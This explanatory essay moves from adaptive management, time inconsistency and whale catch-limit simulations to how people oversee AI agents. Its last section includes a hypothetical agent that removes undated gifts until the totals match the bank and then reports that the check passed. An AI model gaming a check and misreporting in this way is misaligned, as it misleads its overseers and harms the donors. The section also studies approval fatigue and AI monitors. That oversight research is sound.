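Legal scholars have long worried that an agency can avoid a decision now by promising to adapt later. J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman studied court opinions for *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010) and found that agencies often use a weakened form of adaptive management, which the two scholars call "a/m-lite", that looks more like improvisation than planned learning. An agency might approve a mine or a dam on the grounds that it will monitor the effects and respond, without saying what result would require a response.

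In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011), Holly Doremus similarly argues that agencies should use adaptive management selectively. Her conditions are much like those of Williams and Brown: the gap in an agency's knowledge must matter, and the agency must be able to fill it in time and act on the result. More information may not resolve a conflict over who should bear a cost, which was largely the obstacle at Glen Canyon Dam in 2026.

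The same issue decided a case about another small fish, the delta smelt. Pumps that send water to farms and cities in California can kill smelt. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had approved the pumping under a plan in which certain measurements triggered a meeting of biologists. The biologists could recommend changes, and a group of managers could accept or reject them. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal judge rejected the approval. He accepted that the agency could use adaptive management, but found that nothing in the plan made it reasonably certain that anyone would protect the fish after the trigger.

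Courts don't always require such certainty. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a flexible plan for limiting harm from a Wyoming gas field and treated adjustable measures as a responsible way to handle uncertainty. That dispute was mainly about whether the government had properly studied the environmental effects. The Endangered Species Act is more demanding because it requires agencies to ensure that their actions won't jeopardize a species' survival.

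One reply to the critics is to make the triggers enforceable. Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz, in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), describe triggers as commitments an agency negotiates in advance about what it will do if monitoring shows a particular result. People then argue about the response before they know whom it will burden. Later, anyone with the measurements can check whether the agency did what it committed to do.

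An enforceable trigger gives an agency a reason to measure less, or to set the trigger where the system will rarely reach it. The rule may also be wrong. If a court had held the bureau to mile 61 in November 2024, the releases might have stopped while bass could still spawn near the dam. The duck program has largely avoided this tension because its table has so far prescribed the long seasons that hunters want.

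### When others anticipate the planner

Commitment can protect against a planner who is careless or under pressure, but even a perfectly rational and well-meaning planner may need it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them a Nobel prize in economics.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, it is best for the government to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this will build, and the government will then protect them, even if it announced beforehand that it wouldn't.

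An invented example shows how everyone can lose. A town's 100 households share the cost of public works equally. Each would gain $30,000 from living by the river, but without a levee each house there would suffer an expected $100,000 of flood damage. A levee would cost $5 million and prevent all the damage.

| What happens | Gain from living by the river | Flood damage | Share of the levee | Result for each household |
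|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds by the river | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone builds, no levee | $30,000 | $100,000 | 0 | −$70,000 |
| Everyone builds, then the town adds a levee | $30,000 | 0 | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

If every household has built by the river, the town can either accept $10 million of damage or spend $5 million on a levee, so it builds the levee. A household that expects this will build there too, because it will pay its $50,000 share of the levee wherever it lives and gains $30,000 from living by the river. Every household ends up $20,000 worse off than if the town had been unable to change its mind.

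Whether households settle on the flood plain depends on what they expect their neighbors to do. A levee is worth building only if it would protect more than 50 houses, so a household that expects its neighbors to stay away will stay away too. The town can ensure that nobody settles there by banning houses on the flood plain. It could also charge the residents behind the levee its full cost, since $50,000 is more than they gain from the location.

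Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the start is no longer best once others have acted on their expectations, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In the earlier examples, a planner with an accurate model and a long enough horizon lost nothing by being free to replan, because disturbances and growth factors don't depend on what anyone expects the planner to do. Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory, which assumes this independence, is the wrong tool for economic policy when people anticipate the policy.

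Utilities and states affected by Glen Canyon Dam can anticipate the bureau's decisions. Utilities that think a refusal is possible have a reason to lobby for one every spring instead of arranging for replacement electricity. States that expect the federal government to rewrite the river's guidelines in two years may hold back concessions now, in case their offers become the starting point for the next round. A longer commitment would reduce both incentives, but it would also commit the government to forecasts of a river that is changing quickly.

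### Rules with a way out

A rule can leave a planner some discretion by including an escape clause, which allows departures under stated conditions. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret the gold standard this way in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995). Governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold, but they could suspend the promise during a war if people expected them to restore it afterward at the old price. Britain suspended it in 1797, during its wars with France, and restored it in 1821. The expectation that the promise would be restored made it easier to borrow during the emergency.

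A hypothetical dam can show what an escape clause adds. Cold releases prevent an average of $40 million of damage a year. They cost $20 million in an ordinary year and $100 million in the one year in ten when electricity is very scarce. The operator, under pressure from its customers, counts damage to the river at only 40% of its real value.

| Policy | Average net benefit per year, $ million |
|---|---|
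| Release every year, without exception | 12 |
| Release unless electricity is very scarce | 18 |
| Open discretion, impartial operator | 18 |
| Open discretion, operator under pressure | 0 |

The operator under pressure values the prevented damage at $16 million. Releasing cold water costs $20 million even in an ordinary year, so this operator never does it. An impartial operator would do as well as the escape clause, but the public would have to trust it. If nobody can write the exception precisely, the law can let the operator override the rule but penalize it for doing so. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposed this kind of arrangement for central banks, under which a government could overrule the bank but would face a penalty.

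The price of overriding the rule doesn't have to be exact. The dam's operator would save $4 million by overriding it in an ordinary year and $84 million in a year of scarcity. Any price between those amounts would lead the operator to follow the rule in ordinary years and override it in scarce ones. The operator could pay the money into a fund for protecting the river, so that it isn't lost.

The bureau's 2024 decision included exceptions, called off-ramps. The bureau would stop the releases if they proved ineffective or if it expected "unacceptable adverse impacts" on other resources, including hydropower. But outsiders can't check an exception like this against a measurement. If the bureau had named a reservoir level below which it would keep all the water for the turbines, it might have made the same choice in 2026, but outsiders could have predicted it months earlier.

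A written exception for low water would still remove the protection when it was needed most, because bass at this dam are most likely to pass through the turbines and breed when the reservoir is low. The rule would therefore also have to state what the bureau must do instead, such as pay for a barrier in front of the intakes or a set amount of work to remove bass, and who would provide the money.

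## Testing a rule before adopting it: catch limits for whales

Writing down a rule and its exceptions makes a manager more predictable, but the rule may still be a bad one. Finding this out by experience could take most of a century with whales, because their populations grow by a few percent a year at best and surveys of them have large errors. In the 1980s scientists therefore began testing catch-limit rules on simulated whale populations.

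They did this for the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which member countries regulate whaling. In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero. One stated reason was that the available methods could not produce safe limits from such uncertain data (Hammond and Donovan, *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, 2003).

### Why one year's limit is not enough

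The risk of this year's catch limit depends on how managers set later limits. Cooke (1999), in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*, concludes that managers should assess the procedure that produces the limits instead of each limit by itself.

Suppose there are 10,000 whales, their number grows by 1% a year, and the catch limit is 300 a year. If managers keep the limit at 300, no whales are left after 41 years. If they survey the stock after five years, find about 9,000 whales and lower the limit to 50, the population returns to 10,000 about 23 years later. The first year's limit is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only that number can't tell whether it is safe.

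A simple risk assessment projects the population forward under an unchanging catch. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues point out in *Management strategy evaluation* that this overestimates the risk, because managers would adjust the catch in response to new data.

### How the algorithm sets a limit

The IWC's Scientific Committee tested several procedures and in 1991 chose Cooke's, the Catch Limit Algorithm. It is the core of a wider set of rules called the Revised Management Procedure. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) gives the algorithm's equations and constants.

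The algorithm uses only the catch in each past year and survey estimates of the number of whales, with their errors. It can't use whalers' catch rates, the kind of data that made northern cod look more abundant than they were.

It fits these data with a very simple population model:

P(next) = P − C + 1.4184 μ P (1 − (P/P₀)²)

Here P is the number of whales at the start of a year, C is the year's catch, P₀ is the number before whaling began, and μ measures how productive the stock is. The last term is natural growth, which is zero when P equals P₀. With μ at 0.05, a very small stock grows by about 7% a year.

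Three quantities are unknown: μ, D (the present size of the stock as a fraction of P₀) and the bias of the surveys. The algorithm starts by treating every value of μ from 0 to 0.05, every D from 0 to 1 and every bias factor from 0 to 1.67 as equally likely. A bias factor of 1.5 means surveys overestimate the number of whales by 50%. Given the catch record, each pair of values for μ and D implies a complete history of the population. The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the histories that agree better with the surveys, much as the rule was used to reweight the duck models.

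The algorithm is designed to give the surveys less influence than standard statistics would. It multiplies their variances by 16, so a standard error of 20% counts as 80%, and a single surprising survey changes the limit less.

For each combination of values, the algorithm calculates the limit that would apply if those values were known to be true:

L = 0 if D is 0.54 or less

L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54

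The 0.54 is the protection level, below which whalers may take nothing. The calculation gives a distribution of possible limits, and the algorithm uses the one at about the 40th percentile.

Suppose whalers take 5,000 whales from an untouched stock in one season, and a survey soon afterward finds 20,000. If the survey is exactly right, the stock was originally 25,000 and D is 0.8. With μ at 0.025, the middle of its range, the formula gives 3 × 0.025 × 0.26 × 20,000 = 390 whales.

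The algorithm allows a catch of only about 115 whales, because it gives an 11% probability to the stock being below the protection level, where the limit is zero, and because such a short history provides no evidence that μ is as high as 0.025. The table, which ignores the few births since the catch, shows how the limit changes with survey quality and the chosen percentile.

| Standard error of the survey | Probability that D is below 0.54 | Limit at the 40th percentile | Limit at the 52nd percentile |
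|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 115 | 215 |
| 40% | 30% | 25 | 90 |

Doubling the survey error cuts the catch limit at the 40th percentile by more than three quarters, which gives whaling countries a reason to pay for good surveys. A rule based on the best estimate alone would allow the same catch regardless of the survey error.

### A simulated century of whaling

The internal model leaves out almost everything biologists know about whales, including their ages and sexes. The committee needed to know whether the whole rule would work on whales that the model describes badly, so the model itself didn't have to be accurate.

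Scientists use management strategy evaluation to test a rule before adopting it. They build an operating model, a simulation that stands in for the real world, and apply the rule to it. Punt and colleagues stress that the test must cover the complete rule, including how managers collect the data and turn the results into action.

*Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) describes how a rule for setting whale catch limits is tested in simulation. The operating model tracks simulated whales by age and sex and begins with 30 years of past catches. A simulated survey adds a random error to the true number of whales. The algorithm calculates a catch limit using only the survey estimate and the catch record. The operating model then removes that many whales, adds births, subtracts natural deaths and moves on one year. The survey is usually repeated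 every five years. The original trials covered 100 simulated years. Aldrin and colleagues extended theirs to 300 and ran each trial 100 or 400 times with different survey errors.

The trials differ in what is true of the simulated world. The stock may start at 99%, 60%, 30% or 5% of the number the ocean can support, its carrying capacity. Its highest sustainable catch may be 1% or 4% of the stock a year. Other trials add problems that the algorithm isn't told about:

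- Survey estimates are 50% too high, or 50% too low.
- Whalers reported only half of their past catches.
- A disaster halves the population about once every 50 years.
- The carrying capacity doubles, or falls by half, over a century.

Each run produces scores for conservation, catch and stability. The conservation scores are the final population and the lowest population during the run. The catch score is the average catch. The stability score is the average change from one year's catch to the next, divided by the average catch, so a catch that alternates between 90 and 110 scores 20%. For each score, the researchers look at the worst 5% of runs as well as the median, because the median could be good even if the population collapsed in a few runs.

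*Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure*, by Martien, Gregovich and Punt, compares its simulations with earlier ones by Butterworth and Punt. In the earlier simulations, the stock's productivity was not an input to the rule that set catch limits. After a century of whaling under this rule, a stock that started at 30% of capacity recovered to a median of 62% if it was unproductive and 94% if it was productive. The unproductive stock ended between 56% and 66% in 90% of runs.

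### Comparing the candidates

Less whaling leaves more whales, so comparing rules by final population alone would favor whichever rule allowed the least whaling. Researchers therefore first adjust a constant in each rule until all of them leave the same median population in one standard trial. They then compare how the adjusted rules perform in the other trials.

*Variants of the Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) used this method to compare six versions and found no overall winner. Two versions that used the 30th percentile were too cautious with a productive stock that started at 30% of capacity. The whales recovered almost completely, but whalers gave up catches that the stock could have supported. A version that allowed for values of μ up to 0.075 did best in that trial. But with an unproductive stock that started at 60% of capacity, its higher catches left significantly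 fewer whales than the other versions did.

A reviewer who saw only one of these trials would probably have picked the wrong version for the other. The choice between versions depends on how plausible each kind of stock is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Punt and colleagues recommend ranking the trials by plausibility before the final selection. They also want to keep roles separate, with decision-makers setting the objectives and scientists running the analysis.

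### How many whales to leave

The standard trial for tuning uses an unproductive stock that starts almost untouched. Researchers set the percentile so that the stock is at a chosen fraction of carrying capacity, called the tuning level, after 100 years. The 40th percentile corresponds to a tuning level of 0.72, and the 52nd to 0.60.

Norway uses 0.60 for minke whales. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters with the same setting (Japan's RMP Team, *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*). Iceland's advice for 2026 also uses 0.60 and gives the limits at 0.72 for comparison. The figures in the table come from the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus* (2026) and *Minke whale Balaenoptera acutorostrata* (2026).

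| Iceland's recommended limit for 2026 | Tuning level 0.60 | Tuning level 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin whales | 150 | 91 |
| Minke whales, Icelandic coast | 134 | 86 |

According to the institute, the IWC's scientists found every tuning level from 0.60 to 0.72 to be precautionary, so the choice among them is political. Simulations can estimate how each level affects the whale population and the catch, but someone still has to decide how much catch to give up for a larger population.

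The institute describes its setting as keeping the stock at 60% of carrying capacity in the long term. The simulations by Aldrin and colleagues suggest otherwise:

| Tuning level | Median population after 100 years | Median population after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.66 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 73% |

The algorithm's own equations show why the settings converge. As surveys accumulate, the distribution of possible limits narrows, so the choice of percentile matters less and less. If the algorithm knew the stock perfectly, the population would stop changing when the catch equaled the natural growth:

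3μ(D − 0.54) = 1.4184μ(1 − D²)

The μ cancels, and the solution is D = 0.75, which is close to all three results after 300 years. The political choice therefore mostly affects the first century or so, when the lower setting lets whalers take more whales and keeps the population smaller.

Aldrin and colleagues argue that a 100-year test is too short, because whale populations change so slowly that they are still far from settling by then. They propose tuning the rule to the population after 300 years. *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling* (2008) proposes the same and suggests changing a constant other than the percentile, because the percentile has so little effect in the long run. One candidate is the slope, which is 3 in the formula for L. Raising it to 4.72 makes the equation above settle at 70%, and Aldrin and colleagues' simulations gave 69%.

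They also object to percentiles above the 50th. Worse surveys widen the range of possible limits, which can raise a limit set above the median. This didn't happen in the example with 20,000 whales, because the larger survey error also made a limit of zero more likely, but a cautious rule shouldn't depend on that.

Tuning to year 300 alone would ignore the low point in the original tuning trial, where the population reaches its minimum shortly before year 100 and then recovers. Reviewers would therefore still need the results for the first century, which Aldrin and colleagues report separately. Three centuries is also a long time to assume that the ocean's capacity for whales stays within known bounds. In the trials where capacity changes, the researchers hold it constant after year 100, because further change at the same rate seemed biologically implausible to them.

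Norway's fisheries ministry helped pay for this research, and the two new versions would leave fewer whales in the long run than Norway's existing rule. Still, the researchers reported that the version tuned to leave 66% after 300 years might push populations too low in six of the trials.

### Two populations counted as one

The algorithm's strong results depend on the assumption that the whales it manages belong to one population. Some of the original trials included two populations, but with either no movement between them or 0.5% of the whales moving each year. Martien and colleagues tested a wider range of movement rates.

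Researchers simulated two whale populations that managers mistook for one. The surveys counted both together, but whalers took their whole catch from the population nearer the coast for as long as it lasted. That population started at 30% of its carrying capacity, and the test was whether it rose above 54% within a century.

If the populations had equal capacities and were productive, the coastal one always recovered. If they were unproductive, it recovered in 69% of runs when 0.5% of the whales moved each year, and in fewer than 10% at every lower rate of movement.

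More precise surveys made the problem worse. The algorithm allows a larger catch when the survey error is small, but these surveys measured the total for both populations, not the coastal population alone. When the coastal population made up only a tenth of the total and the survey error was 4%, whalers wiped it out early in every run, even though the whales were productive. An error of 4% is unrealistic for most whale surveys, but the coastal population also failed to recover at 17%, which good surveys can achieve.

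Hammond and Donovan explain that, under the procedure, managers guard against this by dividing the ocean into Small Areas and setting a catch limit for each. They use more areas when they are less sure how the populations are divided. This spreads the catch, so whalers can't take all of it near their home port.

Japan's calculation for sei whales treated the North Pacific as a single area. Surveys found 34,718 sei whales there, and the algorithm gave a limit of 202 a year. The team lowered this to 174 because past catches had included more females than males. It planned for whalers to take all 174 in Japan's waters. That is 0.5% of the total, but 3.4% of the 5,086 whales that a 2008 survey found in the western North Pacific. If those whales were a separate, unproductive population, this catch would be several times what they could sustain.

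The team considered whether sei whales formed five separate populations but judged the evidence extremely weak, so it ran no further trials for them, although it did for the other two species. Its genetic tests found no differences between areas, but this is weak evidence for a single population. Martien and colleagues say that most existing methods can't detect the differences that remain when 0.5% of whales move between populations each year. The tags that scientists had shot into whales are stronger evidence. Of eight tags recovered in Japanese coastal waters between 1959 and 1975, five came from whales tagged far offshore. Still, another set of simulations with a separate coastal population would have shown how much harm the assumption of a single population could do if it was wrong.

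A later proposal for minke whales did divide the catch between areas. According to a review published by the Fisheries Agency of Japan, it would have let whalers take 80% of a 167-whale limit on the Pacific side of Japan and the other 20% in another area, and would have closed a strip ten nautical miles wide along the east coast to whaling.

### Adopted but not implemented

The procedure took about eight years to develop. An outside review followed, which the National Marine Fisheries Service announced in the United States in *Whaling* (1994). The Scientific Committee concluded that it had addressed every concern the review raised.

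The International Whaling Commission then accepted the procedure but did not put it to use. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) approved the program and its written specification, and prohibited changes to either without the Commission's express instructions. The Commission had approved a complete feedback policy without seeing any of the catch limits it would produce. The same resolution barred anyone from implementing the procedure until countries had also agreed on inspection, observers and ways to keep total catches within the limits. Nine years later, Hammond and Donovan reported that the Commission had still not implemented it.

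The Commission had good reason to want inspectors, because it had just learned that the Soviet Union had substantially underreported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales. The algorithm treats the catch record as exact. Trials with underreported catches can show how much false records would harm its performance, but they cannot ensure that whalers report honestly or stop at the limit.

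Countries that catch whales commercially have used the procedure on their own. Norway's Institute of Marine Research bases its quota advice for 2026 on a 2021 calculation that covers 2022 to 2027. It surveys the whales part by part over six-year periods, and whalers can carry unused quota over within a period.

This use provides only limited evidence of how well the algorithm protects real whales. In Iceland, whalers caught 17 minke whales in 2017, 6 in 2018 and at most one in any year since, while the recommended limit was above 200. A population that does well under such small catches would have done well under almost any rule.

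### Fisheries after the whales

South African scientists were using the same kind of test for anchovy by the late 1980s and later for sardine. Simulation-tested rules had been routine in the country's main fisheries for about 20 years when Punt and colleagues wrote. Scientists in Europe tested many rules, but governments formally adopted few of them. Punt and colleagues warn that a poorly conducted evaluation is likely to be less useful than an ordinary stock assessment followed by ad hoc advice. Success over a simulated century is weak evidence for a rule if the operating models leave out the problem that matters.

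A recent example is the rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna set out by the international commission for Atlantic tunas (ICCAT 2023). The commission uses the rule to set catches for three years at a time, first for 2023 to 2025 and then for 2026 to 2028. The catch should normally rise by no more than 20% or fall by no more than 35% from one period to the next.

These limits on change protect fishing companies from sudden swings, but they also delay the correction of mistakes. If the appropriate catch suddenly halved, the first cut, of 35%, would still leave the catch 30% too high for three years. Getting back to the original catch after that cut would take three increases, or nine years. Simulation lets managers measure how much the limits increase the risk to the tuna before they agree to them.

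### When surveys fail or nature changes

A tested rule can still face conditions that the tests did not cover. Punt and colleagues recommend that every rule include provisions for "exceptional circumstances", which specify in advance when managers may override it, and that reviews follow a fixed schedule.

The whaling procedure has a rule for missing surveys, called the phase-out. If no new estimate is available in time, the limit falls by 20%, and NAMMCO (2026), an intergovernmental commission for marine mammals in the North Atlantic, provides for further reductions of 20% a year. Whalers therefore can't keep a high limit by letting the surveys lapse. By contrast, when the United States lost two years of duck counts, managers had no agreed rule for how cautious to be.

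Whale surveys fail fairly often. NAMMCO (2017) reports that unusually bad weather ruined Iceland's 2015 minke survey, and that the existing advice, a limit of 224 whales, was valid for three years at most. In 2024, fog and ice kept crews from properly surveying the main fin whale grounds west of Iceland. The committees that review survey results had not yet approved the 2024 estimates when Iceland issued its advice in April 2026, so the phase-out applied.

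Staff forgot to apply the reduction for an old survey to the minke whale limit. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Correction to newly published minke whale advice* replaced the limit of 168 with 134, which is 20% lower. Anyone who knew the rule and the date of the last approved survey could have caught the mistake. If experts had set the limit by judgment, outsiders could not have told whether 168 was a mistake or intended.

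Scheduled reviews deal with changes that a rule doesn't cover. The IWC uses separate simulation-tested rules for hunting by Indigenous communities and reviews them every five years. Brandon and Punt, in *Testing the Gray Whale Strike Limit Algorithm (SLA)*, explain that reviewers check whether the whales' situation has moved outside the range considered plausible in the original trials. If it has, they run new trials and change the rule if it no longer performs acceptably. The US Pacific sardine fishery's rule, based on simulations from 1998, also needed revision after new data changed the estimated link between the environment and the number of young fish.

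This question arose for gray whales in the eastern North Pacific after many of them died in 1999 and 2000. Surveys also suggested that the whales had fewer calves after springs with a lot of sea ice. Brandon and Punt built both findings into a new operating model, added forecasts of sea ice to 2098 and ran 1,601 simulations of each scenario. The rule passed for the kinds of change they simulated. In every scenario, the median population ended above 80% of carrying capacity, and at least 95% of runs ended with the population at 60% or more.

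The scenarios that used the ice forecasts gave the best results, because less ice meant more calves in the model. But in those forecasts, ice falls to less than half of its past average, so the favorable results depend on a relationship between ice and calves that scientists estimated in much icier years.

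## How people review the plans of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a program that runs code, so that its output can change things outside the conversation. A person supervising an agent usually sees much less than the whaling commission did, which could examine a century of simulated results before it approved its rule. Often the person sees only a list of steps that the agent wrote a minute earlier.

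### How an agent works through a long task

The agent reads the request and drafts a plan. It then takes a step with one of its tools, reads the result, and chooses the next step based on everything that has happened so far. If a result doesn't fit the plan, the agent can revise the plan or do something else. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) traces this loop to early systems such as ReAct, in which a model alternated between reasoning and acting.

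The way AI agents plan is similar to receding-horizon control, but their plans are looser. An agent's plan is a few lines of text, and reviewers can't look up the objective function the agent is minimizing, as they could with a model predictive controller.

Much also depends on the harness, the software around the model that determines what the agent can see, which tools it can use and when it has to ask a person. Zhu and Cai keep the model, the harness and the environment separate because the same model can do much better or worse with a different set of commands. They also warn that a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

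### Two good changes and a bad one

Suppose a charity asks an agent to send 2,000 donors their tax receipts. The agent proposes five steps, and the treasurer approves them:

1. Copy the donor list.
2. Merge entries that share an email address.
3. Add up each donor's gifts and check the grand total against the bank statement.
4. Write the receipts.
5. Email them.

At step 2, the agent finds that some couples share an address. Merging their entries would turn two people into one record, so it merges only entries that match in both name and address. At step 5, it learns that the mail service accepts 500 messages an hour, so it spreads the emails over four hours. Both changes depart from the plan, but the treasurer would probably welcome them.

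Suppose that at step 3 the gifts on the list add up to $412,000, while the bank statement shows $400,000. The agent drops undated gifts from the list until the totals match, then reports that the total agrees with the bank. As a result, some donors will get receipts for less than they gave.

A treasurer who compares the actions with the plan will find three departures, and the harmful one doesn't stand out. Sending the emails does the damage, but that action follows the plan. The table lists five things the treasurer could review.

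| What the treasurer reviews | How it could catch the missing gifts | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and limits set beforehand | A rule against leaving out gifts without asking | Nobody thought of the rule |
| The drafted plan | It couldn't | The agent hadn't found the mismatch yet |
| Single actions | The treasurer refuses the command that removes undated gifts | The command looks like routine cleaning |
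| The running record | The treasurer sees the mismatch and the removal together | The record is long, and few people read it |
| The finished result | The treasurer counts the gifts and compares them with the original list | The totals match, and the emails have gone out |

Reviewing the plan would catch other mistakes. If the agent planned to use the calendar year and the tax year ended in June, the treasurer could correct this in a few seconds. Limits on the agent can also help when nobody has foreseen the exact problem. If the agent can't send email until the treasurer allows it, any mistake in the receipts can still be corrected before then.

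### When the plan stands in for the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans together with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent work. When they spotted a mistake midway, they found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to redirect it.

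They put a lot of effort into the plans. Several broke large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and some wrote part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. One had learned not to let an agent work completely unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

But five of the developers also relied on the plan after the work was done. They assumed the agent had followed it, so they checked the plan instead of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this treating the plan as a "faithful proxy". In the charity example, a treasurer who checked only the plan would find nothing wrong.

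The interviews show that experienced people take this shortcut, but not how often it leads to mistakes. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which left little time for an agent to stray from its plan. Agents now work for much longer, so the shortcut has probably become riskier.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review more directly, in an experiment with 248 people. Participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, in a simulated environment. Half the tasks came with a flawed plan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

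Involving people helped repair flawed plans and errors in execution, but it didn't make participants better at judging when to trust the agent, perhaps because the flawed plans looked plausible. They also found the work demanding and became less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current agents. People may well still find it hard to spot a plausible but wrong plan. The study's design also favored plan review, because the agent turned each approved step into one action and didn't replan. Even so, people couldn't reliably tell whether to trust a plan.

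### Approving every action

When an agent asks for permission before each action, people who answer dozens of these requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Asking before each action was long the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It seems safer than asking for approval of a plan, because a person then approves what the agent is about to do instead of a forecast.

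Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A person caught only six of the commands it missed. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted the user before every action.

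Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The result is still strong evidence against relying on a person to approve every command. It is less relevant to mistakes like the charity's, because auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and removing undated gifts from a copied list is none of these.

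According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they judge them well, because most single actions are harmless, and a user may reject a good plan after thinking of something better.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team accounts. This changed how much people review, even though the model stayed the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, instead of letting autonomy grow with the agent's abilities.

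### From approving to interrupting

By February 2026, many users had stopped approving every action. According to figures Anthropic published that month, as summarized by Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

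One explanation is that experienced users had learned to watch the agent and step in when something looked wrong. But people who complete 750 sessions may differ from new users in other ways, such as working on harder tasks. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that the default settings required approval for each action, so some users may have changed them to suit themselves once they knew the product. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

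According to Latent Space, the same study found that only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible. If that is accurate, a reviewer who checked only those actions would have more time for each one, but could miss harmful actions that can be reversed only if somebody notices them soon enough.

### One chance to step in

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how much a supervisor can achieve by checking only the irreversible actions of AI agents. The agents handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task was finished, a supervisor saw the record so far and the action the agent was about to take. It could let the action through or replace it, but could make only one replacement per run.

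The supervisors were five AI models, so the results may not carry over to people. They supervised 87 recorded runs without knowing which 62 had been heading for failure and which 25 for success. Canale and Soulis then restored the shop to its state just before the replacement, made the replacement, and let the agent continue from there five times. For comparison, they did the same with the agent's original action.

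The replacements raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the supervisor. All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, so the differences came mainly from when they stepped in and what they did.

Four of the models also reviewed the failed runs afterward, knowing that each had failed and free to correct any step. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points this way, compared with 31 when supervising live. The other three showed no clear difference between live and later review. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake. Supervisors that did better more often corrected the action itself.

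The charity's treasurer could make the same mistake just before the emails go out. Telling the agent to recheck the bank statement might only lead it to remove the same gifts again. Putting the gifts back and asking where the $12,000 difference comes from would be more likely to work. To do either, the treasurer has to see the record of step 3 as well as the request to send the emails.

The agents in this test made honest mistakes, and the researchers could list the irreversible actions in advance because the shop had a fixed set of tools. An agent that runs its own code can hide an irreversible action inside a longer program, even by accident.

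### Finding the decisions that matter

An AI agent's record may contain hundreds of actions but only a few decisions the user would want to know about. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors could find these decisions and point to the evidence for them.

One of their three sets of 100 examples came from real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor what the user should check. The eight models tested as monitors found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of cases. The range rose to 37–61% when the researchers first grouped each record by what the agent had been asked, what it did and what it replied.

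For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the records to 42% on the longest third. Grouping the evidence raised the average on the longest records to 53%. A treasurer who relied on such a monitor would therefore do better than with no help, but would still miss many of the decisions that mattered.

Another set tested an assumption common among the interviewed developers, that code is correct if it passes its tests. Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 programs so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The charity's check against the bank total failed in the same way, because the agent could pass it without producing correct receipts.

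The researchers also built a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that checks the agent's changes to its own plan. In one case, a method failed and the agent switched to a fallback that also changed how it generated random numbers for each problem. The tool found the change, reported it to the user and restored the original numbers. There were only five such cases, so they mainly illustrate the idea. But a tool like this would have given the charity's treasurer three changes to review instead of the whole record.

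### When to review

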